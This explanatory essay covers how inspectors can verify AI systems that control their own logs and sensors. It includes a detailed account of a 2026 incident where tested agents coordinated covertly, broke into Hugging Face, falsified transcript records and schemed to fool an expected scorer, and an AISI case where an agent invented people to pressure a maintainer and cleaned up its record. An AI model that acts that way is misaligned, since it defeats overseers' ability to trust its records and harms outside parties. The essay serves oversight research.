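# Inspecting AI systems that control the inspection channels

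## What does it mean for an AI system to control the channel it is inspected through?

Inspection is how an outside party finds out what an organisation or a machine has done. A tax inspector reads accounts, a food inspector takes samples and tours the kitchen, and a nuclear inspector counts containers and checks seals. Inspectors depend on logs, sensors, databases, documents, interviews and site visits, because hardly any of them watch the activity as it happens. An *inspection channel* is any such route by which facts about a system reach its inspector.

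Inspected parties have often run these channels themselves, as companies do when they keep their own books. Inspectors can accept this because bookkeeping involves many people, some of whom may reveal a fraud, and because a false entry tends to contradict some other record that the forger forgot or could not reach. An AI system that operates a facility could do all of this work alone, writing the logs, reading the instruments and answering the inspector's letters. A channel is a *controlled channel* when the inspected system can choose or alter its readings. An inspector who has only controlled channels may see only what the system allows, however long she looks.

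### The worry, a reply and an objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), described the underlying worry in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. Developers train machine-learning systems by trial and error against something they can measure, such as reported crime, which is easier to count than crime prevented. As systems get better at changing what is measured, Christiano expects better measurements to stop reflecting progress toward the goal. Automated law enforcement, for example, would lower the number of complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Christiano also warns that training may produce policies (learned rules for choosing actions) that seek influence. These would score well too, because a system gains people's trust and a wider role by scoring well. High scores would then fail to distinguish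 a system that does its job from one that is gathering influence where nobody measures it. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such policies.

His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) applies the idea to a world of automated factories, investment funds and armies. People notice failures and patch them. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, so the owners penalise any audit that someone later corrects. Drones in a war game lose a city and corrupt its communications to make everything look fine, so the generals add satellites. Each patch adds sensors and auditors, and eventually machines build and run those too. By the end, people can learn whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine-learning system.

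An obvious response is for inspectors to visit sites themselves. They cannot examine every site, but they can choose some at random and examine each one in depth. If the system cannot predict the selection, it cannot predict which sites to keep clean. If something is hidden at a fraction f of all sites, and the visits are independent, then n visits find at least one such site with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 5%, sixty visits give about a 95% chance, and this is nearly the same whether there are a thousand sites or a million.

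The objection is that the inspector's evidence passes through AI systems too. The formula assumes that a visit to a bad site always reveals that it is bad. If a visit does so only with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. At q = 1, sixty visits still give a 95% chance of detecting a bad site. The chance falls to 26% at q = 0.1 and about 3% at q = 0.01, and at q = 0 it is zero for any number of visits. Choosing sites at random does not raise q if the AI system controls what every visit reveals.

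The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked through a similar exchange about *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report facts that its cameras do not show, which ARC introduced in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing extra sensors that the AI did not have to predict in training, choosing sensors at random, and running new experiments after the event. ARC answers that the AI may find the extra sensors, that the instruments recording an experiment may also be corrupt, and that people may believe they are running one experiment while something else happens. In its most extreme case, a swarm of tiny machines has replaced the objects in a room with lookalikes and can imitate the result of almost any test, even producing a yolk when somebody cracks an egg. ARC claims only that such failures are possible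 and does not estimate how likely they are. Such counterexamples show that inspection is not guaranteed to work, but they leave open whether it would work on the systems people are likely to build.

ARC thinks the reply has considerable force on that more practical question. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC considers deploying many redundant sensors and studying how each could fail, and remarks that in the modern world it is "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded and left no trace. The inspector's task is also easier than it first appears, because she only has to decide whether the observations could be the product of tampering, not prove that a takeover is under way, and she can be as suspicious as she likes. ARC still has two worries. A sensor reading is ultimately data in a data centre, so a successful takeover could erase whatever the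 sensors had caught. And a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage stops them, looks unstable.

Control of a channel concerns whether true evidence reaches the inspectors, which is a separate problem from whether they can interpret it. Christiano's 2021 story also includes the second problem. Visitors take a factory apart, find masses of components they do not understand, and follow one along the supply chain, but still cannot tell what it is for, even though their evidence reached them intact. Control also has to belong to the system being inspected. That system does not control a camera feed merely because the feed passes through someone else's AI software, although this separation offers little assurance if the two systems would fail together.

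### A water utility run by AI

Suppose one AI system runs a city's water utility. It sets the pumps, doses the chlorine, reads several hundred gauges, and keeps the ledger, a database of every reading, repair, purchase and complaint. It also schedules visits and opens the gate. Once a year, an inspector from the health authority visits to check whether the water is safe and whether the utility has made the repairs it charged for.

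The *ground truth* is the actual state of affairs, as opposed to what any record or sensor shows. In this example, it is what is in the pipes and which repairs were actually made. The ledger, the gauges and the gate are all inspection channels that the system controls. If the inspector brings her own test kit and fills a bottle at a café across town, she has an *out-of-band channel*, one that does not pass through anything the inspected system administers. A small detail can put that channel back under the system's control, such as the laboratory sending its results through the utility's web portal.

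*Measurement tampering* means making measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to indicate. In the utility, every chlorine reading falls within the limits, but the water is unsafe.

An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools) also produces a record called a *transcript*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, describes this as the log of an agent's activity on a task, containing the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to tools and the outputs that the tools return. If the agent does not control the tools, their outputs are especially useful to an inspector because the agent does not write them.

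Records and instruments can be protected in several ways. Something is *tamper-resistant* if it is difficult to alter, like a gauge in a locked steel box. It is *tamper-evident* if alteration leaves a trace that an inspector can find, like a gauge behind a numbered seal that is hard to restore once broken. A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. If the utility printed a commitment to the previous day's ledger in the newspaper each morning, a ledger that was changed later would no longer match the printed value. An *attestation* is a signed statement from a hardware component about what software a machine is running. The inspector could use one to check that the pump controller runs the version she approved.

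The inspector also needs evidence covering the eleven months when she is away. *Continuity of knowledge* is unbroken evidence about an item or site between one inspection and the next. A camera trained on a sealed valve provides this evidence, but an hour's outage breaks the continuity, and she must then examine the valve again. The *trusted base* is the people, devices and software that an inspector must rely on without being able to check them further. Hers includes the test kit, the laboratory, the driver who carried the bottle and the maker of the chip that signs the attestation. Every inspection needs a trusted base, but its size varies, and the inspected system may or may not influence it.

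### Four degrees of control

"Control" covers several powers, and a remedy for one of them can be useless against another.

The mildest form of control is the power to write entries. A system that adds lines to the ledger can record a repair that nobody made or leave out a complaint. But it has to choose the falsehood before it knows what the inspector will ask, and the false entry must then be consistent with everything other people record afterwards, such as the contractor's invoices or the hospital's admissions.

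A system that can alter past entries can wait for the inspector's question and then revise three years of history to fit. Daily commitments prevent this, but they also preserve any entry that was false when the system first wrote it.

Even a truthful, unaltered ledger can mislead if the system chooses what the inspector sees. The system can display four hundred good gauges and omit twelve bad ones, steer her visit to the newest treatment plant, or delay her entry by a day. Random selection is the natural remedy, but it works only if the system must show her the items selected. If she picks gauge 217 and a screen run by the system displays a number, she has no proof that the number came from that gauge.

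The last power is to change the physical thing being measured. Even if the gauge and the ledger are accurate, and the inspector chooses the spot and uses her own kit, she can get a good result because the system has made the water good at that spot for that hour. An out-of-band channel does not prevent this, since it correctly reports conditions that the system arranged.

This kind of tampering takes a lot of work, though. A capable system may be able to change a million database entries almost as easily as one, whereas changing the water takes pumps, chemicals and time, and more of them for every place where the inspector might fill a bottle. If she might test any tap on any day, the easiest way to pass may be to supply clean water. One of ARC's candidate solutions to sensor tampering is to harden the sensors until tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task. The idea suits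 water better than, say, the question of what a factory's products are for, because a tap gives direct access to the thing people care about.

A real system doesn't have to acquire these powers in order. A pump controller might be able to change the water without having access to the ledger, and an office assistant might be able to rewrite the ledger but have no control over the valves. One label also doesn't fit a whole facility, because a system can have different powers over different parts of it. The same system might only be able to add lines to the ledger, yet decide alone who comes through the gate.

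### Deception, and records that are wrong without it

The ledger could give a false picture for two quite different reasons. The system may hold information that the water is unsafe and write entries chosen to make the inspector believe otherwise. This is deliberate deception, and it requires some model of the inspector and of what she will conclude. Alternatively, nothing in the system may aim to mislead anyone. The company trained it to keep readings within limits, and training kept whatever behaviour produced such readings, including behaviour that improved the readings without changing the water. For example, operations that cloud the water might drift, over months of training, into the hours when no gauge takes a reading, so the ledger would be misleading even though every entry was accurate.

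*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a spectrum of ways an AI system could earn a good evaluation without deserving it. They range from flattering the evaluator, to writing code that interferes with the tests people run on it, to producing elaborate false logs, to compromising machines so that a later investigator would struggle to find out what happened. People adopt more extensive evaluations partly to catch the cruder tricks, but these evaluations also give the system a reason to try the next trick. If people catch a system tampering and train against it, the system may stop tampering, or it may tamper only when it can make sure that nobody ever flags the result. Christiano thinks it is unclear which would happen.

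In some cases, there may be no lie to expose. ARC considers a predictive model that selects actions leading to good-looking readings but has no workable way to distinguish readings that are good because things went well from those that are good because of tampering. Even an honest model of this kind could not report to the inspector which had happened. ARC calls this an extremely weird situation and has not shown that it arises in practice.

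How an inspector should plan depends on whether a system's errors come from optimisation or deception. Errors from optimisation collect where the measurements are weak, whether or not an inspection is coming, so a surprise visit or a gauge in a new place has a fair chance of exposing them. The new gauge becomes less useful if the company then trains the system on it too. A deceptive system can prepare for the visit. An inspector usually cannot tell from the ledger which kind of system she faces. When the stakes are high, she has reason to plan for deception, because a channel that stays reliable when a system is trying to mislead her will generally also reveal the errors of a system that is not.

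### How much of this exists

The water utility is hypothetical, as is the world in which AI systems run everything, including inspections. Christiano called the conclusions of his 2023 talk speculative and put the outcomes it describes at "tens of percent", well short of very likely. For the 2021 story, he deliberately assumed that alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and things turn out worse than he expects. Inspectors today can still use channels that AI systems don't control, such as telephoning an engineer, asking for the paper invoices or filling a bottle at a tap.

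AI agents have already had partial control of records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing tried to tamper with logs so that a scoring program would accept their cheating, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

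## What happened when investigators had to rely on records that AI agents could falsify?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what the agents had done and why. Their main evidence was the agents' transcripts, and some of the agents had learned to falsify transcripts. METR published the findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report on the incident.

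### An inspector that did not exist

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a vulnerability in a piece of software to exploit, and the agent must return a *flag*, a string of data that proves the exploit worked. ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30–40%, and OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests.

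OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents at once, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and meant them to have no contact with one another. But they all fetched software from the same internal package store, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

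Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the right flag for any task without exploiting anything. They could have just submitted it, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days on schemes to get past the check they expected, including swapping the target software for an easier version, interfering with the scorer and falsifying their transcripts. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

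So expecting an inspection was enough to make the agents start tampering. They focused on what they thought the scorer would read and mostly left the rest alone.

### Who chose the evidence

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy arrived as 1.2 million entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript covered one agent's run, often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and included the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI staff supplied the data they requested.

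The transcripts that OpenAI's staff supplied changed considerably between visits. On the first visit, at the end of July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When they returned in early August, they tested this set by looking in it for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found the writers of three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%, so it lacked most of the activity behind the attack. OpenAI then invited the investigators back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board.

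The investigators learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. A report based on the first two visits would have left out the most important fact for judging the rest of the evidence.

### What the agents falsified

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. That figure comes from an AI classifier that METR thinks interpreted the question narrowly, and looser criteria put it at around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain records that agents falsified. These records show a different command from the one that ran, or an output that the command did not produce. In one test, a command that should have printed the word "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

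Tool outputs are normally the part of a transcript that an inspector can trust most, but the falsified entries made them less trustworthy. An agent could falsify entries only after taking preparatory actions that the transcript recorded, and it could not use the method to receive information that the transcript left out. After those preparations, nobody could assume that the listed commands were accurate.

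All the falsified entries that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had falsified a long stretch of its transcript or used a falsified entry to cheat successfully. They also found none that had changed earlier entries, though many wanted to because their transcripts already showed them obtaining the flag by calculation. Agents did edit some log files they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those files, as several agents realised before trying anyway. As far as anyone can tell, the earlier entries survived up to 13 July because OpenAI kept the real record where the agents could not reach it.

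In every case METR saw where an agent wrote about its reasons for tampering, it wanted to fool the automated scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare and mostly weak. In one of the strongest, an agent submitted a malicious code change at Hugging Face and labelled it temporary network diagnostics. The agents also made no effort to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why. This was lucky for the investigators, because an agent that had just falsified an entry might celebrate doing so in its reasoning a line later. An agent that wanted to deceive a human investigator would have good reason to disguise its chain of thought as well.

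OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought, and it says that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it depends on the same luck, since these agents wrote down their plans openly.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the falsified records are hard to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a scorer looking for cheats would have used transcripts of that kind. They could both be right if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other runs, but neither organisation explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims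 was outside the agreed scope.

### Tracing messages to their writers

Names on the message board did not reliably identify who had posted, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who was giving orders. The investigators were also unsure at first that a name always referred to the same agent, and they became more confident only when they could match messages to transcripts.

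METR also used this matching as its main test of whether its set of transcripts was complete. It randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased that part. One message remained untraced. (METR's itemised breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the smaller counts must be off by one.) METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

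The sample narrowly supports the first of those figures. With one miss in 100, a one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows about 4.7% of the messages, or nearly 3,000 of the board's roughly 63,000, to have come from agents outside the set. A sample of this size is also likely to miss rare cases. If one message in a thousand came from an agent whose transcript was missing, 100 random draws would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

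The test also cannot reveal deleted messages, only missing transcripts, because it starts from messages that were still on the board. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents trying to delete or edit messages and found several attempts, but none that succeeded. For another purpose, they compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the board contained. METR attributes the excess mainly to posts that failed, for instance because they were too long, and partly to double counting. That is probably right, but deleted messages would also add to the excess, so the comparison cannot rule them out.

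The investigators had to partly reconstruct even the order of events, because the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. They looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI matched the estimates to within a few minutes. But the test favours stretches with many known times, and some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours.

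### What the investigators could not exclude

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under review, and by then the agents had much greater access. OpenAI says that on 19 July agents took control of the computers that ran the package store and read 956 stored secrets. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials.

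With administrator access, an agent could have deleted or rewritten messages before anyone copied the board. METR considers this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but cannot rule it out because it had no transcripts from those days. A tamper-evident log would have shown whether this had happened, but the board was an improvised use of a software cache, and nobody had designed it to serve as evidence.

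Agents had also gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and 13 July, both within the period under review. METR does not know what use, if any, they made of it on 13 July. After the June break-in, OpenAI moved to a fresh installation, which erased everything then on the board. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old installation's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript and no messages from before the move. OpenAI assured them that the missing material included nothing critical to the incident.

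The hardest possibility to exclude is a falsification good enough to leave no sign. METR argues that the crude tests it saw were far from a perfect forgery, and that if agents had been attempting one, it would expect to have found some attempts of middling quality. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the week up to 13 July, when agents announced their advances to hundreds of others on a board that the investigators could read. It is much weaker for the days afterwards, when the agents had more power over the systems and the investigators had no transcripts.

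### GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These analysis agents searched the full set twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with transcripts or deceiving people, and rated the passages they found. Further agents studied the highest-rated passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of results. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to defer substantially to the agents.

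Sol, one of the models under investigation, did much of the reading. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the last visit, 122 recorded Sol's own runs.

Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its write-up of the disguised code change at Hugging Face did not make clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the write-up may have *overstated* the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

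METR found no specific instance of Sol lying. But it says its methods were not robust to deception by the analysis agents, and it is not confident it would have noticed such deception. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and METR suggests that reading about that cooperation might have made collusion more likely.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can check a falsified command that Sol reports by opening the transcript, but there is no passage to check when Sol reports that it found nothing. The figure of 96 transcripts is therefore fairly reliable as a minimum, and METR knows of cases that the search missed, including one by the agent that founded the message board. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, which reflects best on the models involved, is much less reliable because it depends on Sol having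 overlooked or concealed nothing important in more than a thousand transcripts.

METR responds that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, although it believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Models from different developers can make the same errors, but a model from another developer would at least have had no part in the incident.

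### The terms of access

OpenAI decided much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI was investigating it properly.

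OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The private version had contained more than a hundred, so METR had to paraphrase many of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR took no payment beyond the computing credit and kept the right to outline the scope and terms. It opened the report by stating that, apart from the redactions the report points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

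Such an arrangement is easy to criticise, because the company under investigation chooses the dates covered, supplies the records, lends the AI that reads them and edits the result. Here the dates excluded the training runs in which agents had been building message boards since May, as well as the days when they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but readers cannot tell which ones.

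METR stands by its conclusions and considers it very valuable to involve independent researchers early. In a summary published a day after the report, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, says OpenAI set an "excellent precedent" by providing transcripts and access to staff. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during a busy period for the company, and OpenAI twice asked the investigators back after they pointed out gaps.

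The sequence of visits supports both sides. On 3 August, METR proposed a much broader set of data but offered to carry on without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to carry on because assembling the data would have taken substantial time. It provided a fuller set less than two weeks later, after sampling by both METR and OpenAI had shown how much was missing. METR had no right to this data, and got it because it could measure what it lacked and because OpenAI was willing to help. If OpenAI had refused, METR could have reported that most of the activity was missing but could not have found out what it was.

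### What came from outside OpenAI

Investigators had more than the transcripts to identify the attackers, because Hugging Face had investigated the break-in separately. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual account activity around the package store, and responders linked it to ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that on 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account with an outside storage service.

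By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so the old ones no longer worked. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

Matches of this kind are hard to fake. An agent would have had to alter the records of two companies consistently, before either knew what the other would ask. The agents could have reached some of Hugging Face's records, because they had obtained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, but nothing suggests that they prepared for such a comparison. The transcripts also fit Hugging Face's report that it shut the intruders out on 13 July. METR found agents complaining at about that time that their credentials had stopped working. These matches are good evidence about who broke in and when, but they cannot show what the agents were trying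 to achieve or whether the transcripts are complete.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June its monitoring picked up a suspicious scan of its research network, and responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and the alert that ended the tests came 22 days later.

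### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Security monitoring also exposed a smaller incident in the UK, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access switched on and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. On 28 July, staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

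In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

This agent changed the record of its own past actions, which OpenAI's agents had aimed to do but could not. Its purpose was to mislead people, whereas theirs was mainly to mislead a scoring program. The record it changed was its activity on GitHub, the public site that hosted the project. Anyone relying on the public page alone would have seen the cleaned-up version, but AISI had its own transcripts and could compare that version with what the agent had done. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's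 systems. With 122 runs to review, AISI could also combine automated scanning with manual analysis by experts.

Both organisations had general security monitoring of traffic and accounts, which detected the activity late. At AISI, the activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and AISI accepts that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught it sooner. AISI also warns against reading too much into a handful of events under permissive conditions, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It plans an independent review by METR, but AISI and METR were still working out the scope when AISI published its account.

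## What can a controlled channel hide, and how many independent channels does an inspector need?

AISI could see that an agent had cleaned up its public activity because AISI held transcripts that the agent could not change. Hugging Face's records helped the investigators at OpenAI in a similar way. In both cases, people compared a record that AI agents could alter with one that the agents had not altered. How much such a comparison reveals depends on what the second record covers. Even an accurate record doesn't help if it is unrelated to what the inspector suspects was falsified.

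### The redundancy bound

The preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes this dependence exact. It describes each inspection channel by the situations it *separates*, meaning those in which it gives different readings. For example, a fuel warning light separates a nearly empty tank from a half-full one, but not a half-full tank from a full one.

In this model, the inspected system controls a channel if it can make that channel show any reading it chooses while all other channels show their true readings. The inspector checks consistency by accepting a set of readings only if some possible situation would produce all of them. If she accepts the readings, she concludes that she is in such a situation.

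The *redundancy bound* (Proposition 23 in the preprint) states which falsehoods this check misses. The system can pass off the actual situation as a different one exactly when every channel it does not control gives the same reading in both, and the channel it controls gives different readings. If s is the actual situation, s′ the false one, oᵢ(s) the reading of channel i in situation s, and j the controlled channel, the condition is that oᵢ(s) = oᵢ(s′) for every i other than j, and oⱼ(s) ≠ oⱼ(s′).

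To prove this, suppose the inspector accepts the readings and concludes that the situation is s′ when it is really s. The uncontrolled channels gave true readings, which must also fit s′, so s and s′ must produce the same readings on those channels. Her channels could tell s from s′ if they all read truly, so the two situations must differ on the controlled channel. Conversely, if s and s′ differ only on the controlled channel, the system can respond to s by showing the reading that s′ would have produced. Every reading then fits s′, and the inspector has no reason to reject any of them.

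The bound assumes that the inspector compares the channels and that the uncontrolled channels stay accurate whatever the system does with the controlled one. If she files the gauge readings in one folder and the ledger in another, the system can contradict the gauge without anyone noticing. She also has to know which combinations of readings are possible, which takes some understanding of the plant. Mahran notes that a disturbance to the uncontrolled channels may expose a falsehood that the bound allows, or may push a true reading towards the false one and let through a falsehood that the bound rules out.

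If the system controls several channels, the inspector can treat them as one large controlled channel, and the same argument applies. The bound does not cover facts that no channel measures. If nobody tests for lead, the inspector will miss lead in the water whether or not the system tries to hide it.

### Four situations at the water utility

Suppose the water utility's inspector wants to know whether the emergency reserve is full or empty and whether the chlorine dosing is right or wrong. The answers combine into four possible situations, which form six pairs that she could confuse. The AI system's ledger distinguishes all four situations because it records both facts. The inspector also has her own gauge on the reserve, which reads "full" or "empty" regardless of the dosing.

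If the reserve is full and the dosing is wrong, the system can write "full, right" in the ledger. The gauge also reads "full", so the inspector accepts the entry. If the reserve is empty and the dosing is wrong, the same entry fails, because no situation produces a ledger that shows "full" and a gauge that reads "empty". The system can still write "empty, right", which admits the shortage but hides the bad dosing. The system can therefore deceive the inspector in two of the six pairs, both of which concern the dosing.

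Studying the ledger more closely would not close these gaps, because a false dosing entry can fit everything else the inspector knows. She needs a channel that the system cannot influence, such as a water sample that she collects herself and sends to an independent laboratory for testing. The sample shows whether the dosing was right, so the gauge and the sample together distinguish all four situations, and the system can no longer hide the answer to either question.

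A second gauge on the reserve would not have achieved this. Under Mahran's *join criterion* (Proposition 21), another monitor increases what a group can separate only if it separates some pair that no existing member does. This follows from the definitions, since a group separates a pair whenever at least one member does. Mahran therefore counts two monitors that draw the same distinctions as one. Software testers apply a similar rule when they drop a test because the others already cover everything it does. For the same reason, an inspector gains no independent channel by asking an AI model to explain itself in text that it already controls, and she may gain little from several AI judges that share blind spots.

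Now suppose the gauge starts reporting through the AI system's network. The instrument is the same, but the system can choose the reading that reaches the inspector, so the gauge has become a controlled channel. She can still use the sample to check the dosing, but the system can hide an empty reserve. Without the sample, the system could make any of the four situations look like any other.

| Channels the system does not control | What they separate | Pairs open to deception, out of six |
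|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 |
| Gauge | Full from empty | 2 |
| Two gauges | Full from empty | 2 |
| Sample, with the gauge on the AI's network | Right dosing from wrong | 2 |
| Gauge and sample | All four situations | 0 |

A real ledger records far more than two facts. If the inspector also wants to know whether the utility repaired a pump, there are eight possible situations, which the gauge and the sample sort into four pairs. Only the ledger distinguishes the two situations in each pair, so the system can lie about the repair without being detected. No inspector will have her own channel for every ledger entry, but she can list the facts that only the ledger shows, decide which matter, and look for outside evidence of those, such as the contractor's copy of an invoice.

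### When nobody knows which sensor is false

If the inspector trusts her gauge, she knows what to believe when it contradicts the ledger. But often she will know only that some of her sensors may be corrupt, not which ones. Control engineers call this problem *secure state estimation*, which means working out the actual state of a plant, such as its levels and flows, when an attacker has corrupted some of its sensors. This research is motivated by attacks such as the one in January 2000, when an attacker took over valve controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage.

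*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) considers a plant that has p sensors and whose state changes by known linear rules. An attacker controls up to q of the sensors, the same ones throughout, and can make them report anything. The defender knows q but not which sensors the attacker controls. The defender can recover the state if some procedure always finds it, whatever the state is and whatever the attacker makes the sensors report.

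No procedure can reliably reconstruct the state if two different states could each explain the same readings with q or fewer corrupted sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that ruling this out requires any two different states to produce different uncorrupted readings on more than 2q sensors over time. There are only p sensors, so q must be less than p/2. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) also states that nobody can be sure of reconstructing the state correctly once an attacker controls p/2 or more of the sensors.

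For example, if an attacker controls at most two of four gauges on the same reserve, and two read "full" while two read "empty", no analysis of the readings can show which pair is corrupt. A fifth gauge makes the split three to two. At least one of the three that agree must then be outside the attacker's control, so their shared reading is correct.

For almost all linear systems, the defender can tolerate corrupted sensors as long as they make up less than half of the total. But the exceptions matter, because real sensors are often not interchangeable. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a standard model of a power network with 35 sensors, of which 34 measured power and one measured the rotor angle of a generator. In 200 simulations for each number of corrupted sensors, their method recovered the state every time with up to four corrupted sensors, and more than 90% of the time with up to twelve.

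However, they never let the attacker corrupt the rotor-angle sensor, and the other 34 sensors do not determine the state without it. By their own condition, the network therefore cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor in the worst case, although a simple count of sensors would suggest 17. Such weak points are also hard to find in general. The straightforward way to calculate a plant's tolerance can require testing every subset of its sensors, and 35 sensors have about 34 billion subsets.

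An inspector who only wants to know whether something is wrong needs much less. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that, without measurement noise, a defender can detect any corruption of up to q sensors if the remaining readings still determine the state when any q sensors are removed. Five gauges on one reserve meet this condition for q up to four, because one sound gauge will contradict four that show the wrong level, though the contradiction doesn't identify the false gauges. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) makes the same distinction for groups of sensors. If no state is consistent with both of two groups, at least one sensor is corrupt, but the operator may not know which. Detection alone may be enough for an inspector who can then check in person.

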